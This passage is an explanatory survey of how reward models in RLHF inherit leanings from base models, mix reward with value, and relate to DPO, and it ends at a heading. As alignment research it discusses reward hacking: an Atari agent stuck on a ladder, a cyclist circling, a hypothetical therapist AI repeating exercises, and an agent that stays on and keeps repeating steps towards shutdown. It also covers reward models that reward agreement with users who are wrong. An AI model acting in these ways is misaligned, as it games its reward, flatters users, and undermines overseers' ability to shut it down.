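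The "worst thing" prompts help check whether a base model simply makes certain words score well everywhere, perhaps because they are common in its training text. If it did, the order would be the same for both questions. For agency and communion it reversed, with Llama-based models ranking communion words higher as answers to "the worst thing". In a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, words for care reversed in the same way. But Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both questions, and Gemma-based models did the same with words for loyalty and sanctity. Those three differences look more like a general tendency to score certain words highly than like values.

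### The same lean before reward training

Christian and colleagues then measured the probabilities that the base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, give to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. They found the same lean and the same reversal, both in the instruction-tuned versions, which developers have already trained to follow requests, and in the versions that had received only pretraining. The reward models start from instruction-tuned networks, so if only those versions had shown the lean, it could have come from Meta's or Google's own preference training.

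To see what most separates the two models without choosing words in advance, the team compared their probabilities for every token the two vocabularies share. If Gemma gives an answer probability p and Llama gives it q, then log(q/p) is, up to scale and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under a KL penalty. Taken directly, this ratio mostly picks out junk. A token that goes from p = 10⁻¹² to q = 10⁻⁸ has a log-ratio of 9.2, while a word that goes from 0.1 to 0.5 has only 1.6, although nobody would ever see the first token in an answer. The team therefore weighted the ratio by the average probability:

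score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

The common word now scores 0.48, and the junk token scores less than a ten-millionth. To test the score, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words, including "obedience" and "duty", and all ten ranked highest.

In the comparison between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap mostly grew with model size. These pairings are far from independent because they involve only ten models from two families, but the consistent result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

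### Identical comparisons on different bases

Published reward models differ in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own in pairs, one from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and one from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Both models in a pair were trained on the same comparisons for two passes, with the same Bradley–Terry loss, learning rate and batch size. Training adjusted the networks only through small matrices added to them. One pair learned from 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection. Four other pairs learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback collection.

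During the Skywork run, the team saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the token search on it. The gap between the two bases was widest in the first copy, narrowed over the next few, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training without closing. The words that moved most were consistent with this narrowing. The Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "decision".

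Each network had processed 16,000 comparisons by the time its first copy was saved. A new reward head has no consistent lean, so the lean probably arose as the head learned to predict the labels from the base model's features, much as in the recipe example. The details of that process remain unknown.

Across the finished pairs, the gap shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and the choice of collection made little difference. The team estimates that it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. In two cases even that was not enough:

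- Reward models that started from Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma-based ones. Their gap to the others did not narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened, and it was still there after 106,000 comparisons.
- A pair of published reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had kept the base model's word-predicting layer and added a penalty that preserves the network's ability to write text.

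The penalty in the second case may well have kept the gap from closing, since it holds the network close to its base model. The two models that ranked "freedom" and "love" first in 2025 were also of this kind, so the best-known example may show a larger effect than ordinary training produces.

### Outside supply by degrees

The 106,000 choices carry at most 13 kilobytes of information, yet they offset much of a lean that the base model acquired from an enormous amount of text. The base model's contribution is more like a first guess, which the labellers' choices can override on questions that the comparisons bear on. The guess remains on other questions, such as what the greatest thing in the world is, where presumably very few labellers compared one-word answers.

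Whether the reward comes from outside is therefore a matter of degree, at least if "outside" means from the labellers. The experiments don't establish that enough data would always close the gap. The Skywork run levelled off early, the Qwen-based models did not converge, and the team tracked only agency and communion out of the many dimensions on which bases might differ. The longer runs gave the networks more training steps as well as more data. What the labellers don't supply still comes from people, namely those who wrote the pretraining text and those who tuned the base model, although they never chose it as a reward.

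Comparing base models also can't reveal a bias that all of them share. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score possible answers to opinion-survey questions, then compared the scores with the replies of 60 demographic groups. How closely the scores matched the replies overall depended mainly on the model, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. That common order might come from similar pretraining text or from similar preference data, and the comparison cannot separate the two. Christian and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern using rankings of things, people and ideas by more than 12,000 users of a website. The rankings from ten reward models correlated at 0.55 with each other but only at 0.29 with those of the users, who were not a representative sample.

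### Differences that come from chance

Two base models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text, can also lead to different rewards. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five such copies of Google's T5 language model, then trained five reward models from each copy on the same human labels. All 25 were about equally accurate on new comparisons similar to those in their training data. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often.

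This strengthens the claim that labels don't fully determine the reward, but it weakens the inference from "the base matters" to "the base has values", since five copies of T5 trained on samples of the same text have no obvious differences in outlook. Chance also affects reward training itself. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten identically trained reward heads on a single frozen Gemma model, with 20,480 weights in total. Their scores for the same answers still differed by more than a constant offset, which the paper attributes to limited data and randomness in the training procedure.

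Christian and colleagues answer that random seeds should produce scattered differences, while Llama and Gemma differ in the same direction across versions and sizes. This is a good reply, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the published reward models and the base models' own probabilities. They trained only one reward model per base in each condition of their controlled experiment, so that experiment alone can't show how much the gap would vary between runs.

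### Knowledge, values and word statistics

A reward model might inherit knowledge from its base model, such as which answers are correct. It might also inherit values, meaning a preference for some answers over others when no fact settles which is better, or a preference that persists even when the network has the relevant fact. Or its scores might follow how likely certain words are in text.

The evidence for inherited knowledge is the least surprising. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same preference data. Replacing Llama 3 with the best base of similar size improved RewardBench results by 3 to 14%. The base models' scores on several ordinary language-model tests correlated with reward-model accuracy at 0.8 or higher, so a base that is better at reading and reasoning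 generally makes a better reward model. Malik and colleagues report that two Skywork reward models, each with about 8 billion weights, scored almost the same on mathematics (77.6% for the Llama-based model and 77.0% for the Qwen3-based one), but the Llama-based model scored higher on factual accuracy (84.6% against 79.9%).

These are differences in skill, because the same standard applies to both models. Other cases are harder to classify. Ahrabian and colleagues' reward model chose the better answer on 64.7% of safety questions when they started from the plain pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, and on 84.9% when they started from a version that other developers had fine-tuned on example answers. The fine-tuned base may have been better at recognising a harmful request, or it may already have learned a norm about when to refuse.

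Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, come closest to separating knowledge from values. They kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to each question and checked how often the reward model now favoured answers that agreed with the suggestion. They also attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured whether the reward model's preferred level of confidence correlated with its accuracy.

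| Base model | Reward training | Favours the user's wrong answer | Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | Skywork | 24% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork | 31% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Skywork | 43% | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Allen Institute for AI | 58% | 0.27 |
| DeBERTa, an older and smaller model | OpenAssistant | 63% | 0.00 |

All of these reward models could pick out the right answer, yet they often rewarded agreement with a user who was wrong. In that sense, the reward depends on more than the knowledge in the network. But the table doesn't show that the base model causes the problem. Among models of about 8 billion weights, changing the base but keeping the Skywork training moves the figure from 31% to 24%, while changing the training but keeping the Llama base moves it from 31% to 58%. The comparison is rough because each model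 was tested on the questions it could answer, but here the reward training seems to matter more than the choice of base.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove such biases. For each bias, they estimated a direction p in the final representation h and replaced h with h − α(p · h)p before passing it to the reward head. With α = 1, this deletes everything h contains along p. Deleting the directions for confidence raised the correlation for the Skywork model on Qwen3 8B from 0.18 to 0.39. The network evidently had information about when it was right, which a blanket reward for sounding confident had obscured. The same deletion lowered the correlation on the two Llama-based models, so there it removed useful information along with the bias. The method failed for agreement with wrong users, because reducing it also reduced agreement with users who were right or did other damage.

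Reward scores also correlate with word statistics. In 2025 Christian and colleagues found that common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. After they controlled for how positive or negative a word is, the effect was still significant in two of the ten models for the "best thing" question, five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspected that the effect came from the base models, which learn word frequencies in pretraining. Fein and colleagues tested whole answers and measured how much more probability one language model assigned to each text than other language models did. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models.

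The reversal on the "worst thing" prompts shows that word frequency alone doesn't explain the lean toward "freedom" or "love". But the probability a language model gives "freedom" as an answer is an estimate of what people would write, and a reward model is trained to estimate what labellers would choose. Llama and Gemma may have learned different estimates of what people care about. The lean could then be a belief about human preferences, and possibly a false one. A policy trained against the score would still receive more reward for one word than for the other, so a belief in the reward model can function as a value in the policy.

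### Reward models that contradict their labels

If base models supply part of the reward, reward models might be expected to contradict some of the labels they were trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found many such cases in a comparison of an OpenAssistant reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF. Agreement with the human choices rose from 57% to 74%. The trained model scored the rejected reply higher on the other 26% of pairs. On 8% of all pairs, the model matched the human choice before training but not after.

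The team also asked GPT-4 Turbo which reply in each pair was more helpful or harmless. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label 86% of the time when the reward model had matched that label both before and after training, but only 34% of the time when the reward model had contradicted it both times. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two networks may share a representation of helpfulness and harmlessness from pretraining, but say they cannot test this without the pretraining data.

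Noisy labels are a simpler explanation. The reward model's 74% nearly matches the earlier estimate of about 75% for a perfect predictor on HH-RLHF. Two competent judges would also tend to reject the same labels if those labels were mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo rated 73% of the pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness, which suggests that many choices were close to arbitrary. So these contradictions alone do not show that the base model's own values shaped the reward.

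### From single words to trained policies

One-word answers are a narrow test, since chatbots rarely give them. In 2025, Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, and words such as "LOVE" and "LIFE" again appeared near the top. But the search they describe used a single Gemma-based reward model, so it doesn't show whether the gap between base models persists in longer text. The T5 experiment, which used whole summaries and replies, shows that the base model can change which full answer scores highest, but not that these changes involve agency and communion.

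*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied trained policies instead. In its test, someone asks a speaker for an opinion on, for example, a cake they baked. Given the speaker's true opinion on a scale of one to five stars, the language model picks one of eight phrases as the reply. A psychological model of politeness then estimates how much weight the choices give to being informative, being kind and appearing a certain way. The team trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference collections, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using reinforcement learning against a reward model and a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons.

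The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. As expected from what each dataset rewards, UltraFeedback shifted both models towards informativeness and HH-RLHF shifted them towards kindness. But Qwen gave more weight to informativeness than Llama throughout training, and neither dataset closed the gap.

This difference can persist without a biased reward model. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single Llama-based reward model scored both policies, so the remaining difference must come from the policies' own starting points. The KL penalty tends to preserve such differences. In ordinary RLHF, a base model can thus influence the outcome through both the reward and the policy. Using unrelated base models for the reward model and the policy is not an easy fix, because Malik and colleagues found that this can make results much worse.

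One measure in the politeness study did converge. It describes how much a speaker wants to appear informative rather than kind, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under reinforcement learning, all four combinations of base model and collection ended near 0.7, while under direct training Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed lower. The shared reward model may have caused the convergence, but Murthy and colleagues did not vary it, so their data can't show whether it did.

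## Beliefs inside human preference labels

Labellers' choices are the part of a reward model's input that most clearly comes from outside, but they depend partly on what the labellers believe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her pick vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

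Alice makes the same choice either way, so a reward model trained on that choice may reward vegetables in both cases. Her belief about nutrition then becomes part of the reward. If the belief is false, the policy can learn the truth about nutrition and still receive more reward for vegetables.

### Reward mixed with value

In the language of reinforcement learning, what Alice enjoys now is reward, and the good she expects to follow is value. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward r̂ *conflates* the two if, apart from a shift and a positive rescaling,

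r̂(s) = (1 − β′) × r(s) + β′ × V\*(s).

Here r is the person's true reward and V\* is the value function of the best policy. The degree of conflation, β′, is above 0 and at most 1, and is unrelated to the KL weight β. At β′ = 1 the learned reward is the value function. The authors acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit this formula exactly.

Conflation rewards the agent for being in situations that people are glad to reach, which is harmless in the corridor. With the reward in the left cell, r is (1, 0, 0) and V\* is (10, 9, 8.1), so every mixture of the two is still highest in the left cell, where the agent can stay forever.

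### The three-state example

Marklund and colleagues constructed a small world in which the agent cannot stay at its goal. It has three states and two actions:

| State | True reward | If the agent stays | If the agent moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common state | 0 | remains there | reaches the means with probability ε, otherwise remains |
| Means | −1 | remains there | reaches the end |
| End | M | returns to the common state | returns to the common state |

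They judge a policy by its average reward per step. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. A round averages 102 steps and earns 999, or 9.79 per step. An agent that never leaves the common state earns 0, and one that stops at the means earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Without discounting, the value of a state has to be measured against this average. V\*(s) is r(s) − 9.79 plus the expected V\* of the next state. Only differences matter, so V\* of the common state can be set to 0. That gives

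- V\*(end) = 1,000 − 9.79 + 0 = 990.2,
- V\*(means) = −1 − 9.79 + 990.2 = 979.4.

The means is worth nearly as much as the end because it is one step away, although its own reward is negative. Its mixed reward is −(1 − β′) + 979.4β′, which grows quickly with β′:

| β′ | Mixed reward per step for stopping at the means | Average mixed reward for always moving | Best policy under r̂ | True average reward |
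| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 9.79 | always move | 9.79 |
| 0.01 | 8.80 | 9.89 | always move | 9.79 |
| 0.02 | 18.61 | 9.98 | stop at the means | −1 |

The agent switches to stopping at β′ ≈ 0.011. Stopping yields roughly β′M − 1 per step and moving on yields roughly εM, so the agent stops once β′ exceeds about ε + 1/M. This threshold approaches zero as the end becomes more valuable and harder to return to. In the appendix to an extended version, Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β′, stopping is the best policy under r̂ whenever ε < β′/3 and M > 9/β′².

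The theorem states that for any given degree of conflation, β′, there is a world in which it is disastrous. In any one such world, though, a small enough β′ does no harm. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the values behind the paper's diagrams, β′ is harmless up to about 0.13.

### Where slight conflation does harm

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment this sensitive. Some states have a high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, and others have a high value and are easy to visit often but have a reward well below average. The corridor's middle cell is of the second kind, but the agent loses nothing because it can stay in the left cell permanently. Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for the three-state world and leave a general version to future work.

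Their best real example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on this game with a learned reward, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows a high learned reward as the agent climbs. This fits conflation well, but nobody measured β′. A reward model trained on too few clips of what comes after the ladder might produce the same behaviour.

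The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist washing their hands for, say, a minute, and then for longer and longer. A reward model trained on therapists' choices between transcripts would probably reward each short success. A cured patient leaves, which ends the reward, so the AI might earn the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A well-intentioned provider would notice and fix this, but the AI might then get stuck at some other intermediate step. Similarly, if a person wants an agent to shut down and the reward model rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent may earn more by staying on and repeating those steps.

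### How value gets into the learned reward

Christiano and colleagues' method adds up the rewards within each video clip and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals. It therefore assumes that labellers ignore what would happen after a clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a more realistic model, in which people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, the sum of its rewards plus the value of the state in which it ends.

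Suppose two clips start in the same state and last one step. The reward of the starting state cancels, so the labeller's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two final states. The standard method has no term for value, so it attributes the whole difference to reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This is full conflation (β′ = 1), which in the three-state world with ε = 0.01 produces the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01.

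The proof works for any value function the labeller has in mind, correct or not, so a labeller's mistaken expectations also become part of the reward. With longer clips, more of the score comes from rewards inside the clip, and the result is a blend of reward and value. The paper predicts severe misalignment there too, but proves it only for one-step comparisons.

Chatbot labellers usually compare complete answers, so they don't have to predict how an answer will continue. Their beliefs are about what will happen outside the text, such as whether the code will run or the advice will help. The reward model then learns to reward whatever features of an answer they took as signs of a good outcome. An agent can get stuck repeating a rewarded intermediate step only if it can keep returning to that step, so this problem is more likely in long conversations and multi-step tasks with a reward at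 every step than in single answers.

### Rewards for progress that leave the goal unchanged

Designers who write reward functions by hand often add rewards for progress, because an agent rewarded only at the end learns slowly. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to its destination, and it learned to ride in circles without arriving.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to pay for progress that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

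γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. If Φ is higher near the destination, approaching it earns a bonus and riding away incurs a cost. Over a whole path, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only −Φ(s₀), for the starting state, is left. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best, whatever the transition function is. Apart from positive rescaling, Ng and colleagues show that any other change to the reward can make a bad policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

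Conflation rewards the agent for being in a better position, whereas potential-based shaping rewards it for getting there. In the undiscounted three-state world, shaping adds Φ(means) − Φ(means) = 0 when the agent stays at the means, so its reward is still −1 per step.

The potential can even be the optimal value function itself. In the corridor, this means Φ = (10, 9, 8.1). Every correct move has a shaped reward of 0, while leaving the left cell gives −0.9, going right from the middle gives −1.71, and pushing against the right-hand wall gives −0.81. An agent that looks only one step ahead can therefore behave perfectly. A reward can thus contain the whole solution to a task without changing the best policy.

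This shaped reward is called the optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). It seems fragile in practice. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Bradley Knox and others in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated it.

### Two labellers who always agree

Shaping also explains why people's choices may not show whether they value something as a means or as an end. Two hypothetical people, Ann and Bob, label clips from the corridor. Ann wants the agent to be in the left cell and thinks ahead. Bob dislikes each wrong move for its own sake, by exactly the amounts above, and expects nothing good or bad to follow.

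Ann and Bob watch two clips, one in which the agent goes from the middle to the left and one in which it goes from the middle to the right. For Ann, the leftward clip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the rightward clip is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. For Bob, they are worth 0 and −1.71. The difference is 1.71 for both people, so under the Bradley–Terry formula each picks the leftward clip 85% of the time.

The same holds for any two clips that begin in the same cell, whatever their lengths. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and subtracting Φ from the value function changes a clip's bootstrapped return only by −Φ(s₀), which cancels between clips with the same start. Assuming that labellers have accurate beliefs doesn't help, because Ann and Bob both do. Under Bob's reward, the best policy does earn nothing more from any cell.

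Confusing Ann with Bob would do no harm because their rewards have the same best policy. The danger is that comparisons from the same starting state don't determine the constant added to the reward for that state. The similar constant for each prompt in a chatbot's reward model is harmless, but an agent that moves between states chooses its next state, and will seek out states whose constant is too high. If the constant is −V\*(s), the learned reward is the harmless optimal advantage. If it is zero, the agent in the three-state world stops at the means.

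### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. The analysis assumes a finite environment and people who behave exactly as the learning method supposes.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
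| --- | --- |
| All the optimal actions in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour of someone who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | potential-based shaping; shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories from the start | shaping with an equal potential in all starting states; changes to transitions the agent can never reach |
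| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | changes to impossible transitions only |

The result in the last row, that enough comparisons of short clips determine every reward that matters, assumes that labellers judge a clip only by the reward inside it. Marklund and Van Roy reject that assumption. The result also relies on labellers erring more often when two clips are close in value, because the error rate then reveals the size of the gap. If a labeller never errs, the comparisons reveal only which clip is better, and Skalse and colleagues show that this can leave more of the reward undetermined.

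Behaviour does not reveal how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, which matters when the probabilities of those outcomes change. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 0 for the outcomes have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, so we cannot tell from someone's behaviour which pair is right. If the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, the first pair averages 0.9 and the second still averages 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards inferred from such behaviour can be wrong by any amount wherever the transition probabilities have changed. A reward learned in this way therefore depends on the transition function of the world it came from. The problem does not arise if reward depends only on the state and the action, and not on the outcome.

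### Preferences and rationality

These results all assume a known link between what people want and what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns R into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation, but nothing about the planner.

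Every reward is then compatible with every policy, because the planner might ignore the reward altogether. The corridor agent that always moves left has at least four explanations:

- It wants to be in the left cell and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the left cell and always picks the worst plan for getting what it wants.
- It wants nothing, and its planner makes it move left regardless.
- It enjoys the act of moving left and never looks ahead.

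More observation cannot show which pair of planner and reward is correct, since the observer already knows the agent's entire behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether preferring the simplest explanation would help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies each pair. Each of these pairs generates the agent's policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. Explanations in which the agent wants nothing or never looks ahead add only a few lines to a program for the policy, so they are close to the minimum length. The explanation with the opposite reward is about as long as the true one, since it only reverses the reward and the planner.

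A sensible account of a real person is probably much longer, because it would have to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is longer, and their proofs require a programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward are short.

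People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. One such assumption, built into the Bradley–Terry model, is that people are more likely to choose the answer they value more. Without it, the labels would fit equally well with a reward of −r and labellers who try to pick the worse answer. Nobody takes that possibility seriously, and a weak assumption is enough to exclude it. Identifying which of a labeller's choices come from a false belief is much harder, because it requires a model of what the labeller believes.

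### Modelling what labellers believe

For beliefs about the future, such a model exists. A developer can use Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return to fit a reward function and a value function together, instead of crediting everything to reward. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy says that a system can learn both functions from choices. As Ann and Bob show, the comparisons must include clips with different starting states, or the developer must restrict the form of the reward, for example by letting it depend only on the current state. Even so, Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating goals from beliefs may require weaker assumptions when the data are choices between clips than when they are observations of people's own behavior.

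*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) deals with labellers who misunderstand what the AI has done. It describes the AI's behaviour with two lists of features, one for the features the behaviour actually has and one for those the labeller believes it has. The labeller's choices depend on the believed features, but what the labeller wants depends on the actual ones. With a model of the labeller's beliefs, a developer can learn from the choices how much each feature matters and then apply those weights to the actual features.

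One of their examples concerns code with a security hole that the labeller fails to notice. Suppose that the features are how well a program works and whether it has a hole, and that the labeller's weights are 1 and −5:

| Program | Actual features | Believed features | Labeller's score | Score from actual features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, with a hidden hole | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | −4 |
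| B, with no hole | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C, with an obvious hole | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −4 | −4 |

The labeller slightly prefers A to B and strongly prefers B to C. An ordinary reward model might learn too small a penalty for holes, or penalise only those that are easy to spot. A developer who knows that the labeller missed the hole in A can recover the weight of −5 from the comparison between B and C. The corrected reward then ranks B above A, reversing the labeller's choice.

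This works only because the labeller noticed the hole in C. If labellers never notice holes, the second weight never affects their choices, so it cannot be learned from any amount of data. Under Lang and Forré's general condition, the choices are enough when every permitted change to the weights that preserves all the labeller's scores also preserves the scores from the actual features.

Developers rarely know exactly what a labeller believes, so Lang and Forré also consider belief models that only *cover* the true one, meaning that they can express it. They suggest building these from the internal representations of large pretrained networks. One representation would stand in for the actual features, and another for the features as the labeller believes them to be. The second would come from a network adapted to share the labeller's point of view. Developers would fit a reward to the labeller's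 choices using the believed features, then use it with the actual features.

The proposal can work only if the networks represent the features that people care about, the adapted network makes the same mistakes as the labellers, and the weights learned from believed features carry over to actual ones. It would also give the pretrained network more influence over the reward, since which choices are treated as mistakes would depend on its knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the choices alone cannot confirm that a belief model is right. Developers would need other evidence, which they could get, for example, by asking labellers what they think a program does, or by planting security holes and counting how many the labellers find.

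## Training without a separate reward model

Ordinary RLHF uses one network to score answers and another to write them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the scoring network is unnecessary. Its method trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, so the reward is defined only by how the policy's probabilities relate to those of the model it started as. The method is based on the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

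### The optimal policy in closed form

As before, ρ is the starting model, which most papers write as π_ref. For a given prompt x, define a new policy by

π\*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

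If we put this expression for r into the objective, the terms in ρ cancel:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, ρ) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π\*).

Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

The table works this out for three possible answers with β = 0.1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × exp(r/β) | Optimal probability |
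| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

C has the highest reward, but B is the most likely answer because the starting model gave it a higher probability than C. Halving β makes C the most likely, at 0.66. The optimal policy is a product of what pretraining made likely and what earns a high reward, so its probabilities alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

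The second equation recovers the reward from the two policies, apart from a constant for each prompt. With β = 0.1, an answer whose probability has doubled has a reward 0.069 higher (0.1 × log 2) than one whose probability is unchanged.

### Direct preference optimisation

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. But β log Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Rafailov and colleagues therefore replace the output of the reward head with the *implicit reward*, r̂ = β log(π/ρ). The loss for a pair becomes

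−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / ρ(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / ρ(y⁻ | x))).

Minimising this loss adjusts the weights of the policy itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward or value network, and the policy doesn't generate any answers during training.

At the start of training, π equals ρ, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a predicted probability of 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference in implicit reward is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, which raises the prediction only to 0.53. To reach 0.88, the ratio of the two probabilities must grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Small changes to each token can produce this factor, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both answers have 100 tokens, raising each token's probability by about 10% in the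 preferred answer and lowering it by about 10% in the rejected one is enough.

Removing the reward model did no visible harm in Rafailov and colleagues' tests of DPO, which used models with up to 6 billion weights. On the Reddit summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF with the usual algorithm, PPO. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in training, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

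DPO gives developers no separate reward to replace before training the policy. To change the goal, they have to change the comparisons and train again. Reward is still a separate input in the derivation, but the algorithm takes only comparisons and a starting model. Anyone with both the starting and trained models can compute the implicit reward afterwards.

### Any two models define a reward

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function can be written as β log(π/ρ) for some policy π, up to a constant for each prompt. Conversely, if π and ρ are any two language models that give every text a probability above zero, the closed form implies that π is exactly the optimal policy for the reward β log(π/ρ) when training starts from ρ. This holds even if neither model was trained from the other, which is why the earlier comparison of Llama and Gemma could treat a ratio of their probabilities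 as a reward.

A language model therefore has no single implicit reward, because the result depends on the model chosen as ρ. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on examples and then trains it on preferences, and two answers have these probabilities at each stage:

| Answer | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

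With β = 0.1 and the pretrained model as ρ, the final model's implicit reward for A is 0.23 higher than for B. With the fine-tuned model as ρ, it is 0.069 lower. Both calculations are correct for the same final model. The size of the reward is also arbitrary unless β is known, since multiplying β by ten multiplies the reward by ten.

This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any behaviour fits any reward if one can choose the planner freely. Here ρ and β take the planner's place, so we learn nothing about a policy from the fact that some reward makes it optimal. An implicit reward is informative when we have independent evidence of how the policy came about, as we do after DPO, where ρ and β are known and human comparisons shaped the ratio π/ρ. Without such evidence, β log(π/ρ) only restates how two models differ, and computing it requires running the policy whose behaviour it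 is supposed to explain.

### Language models as judges

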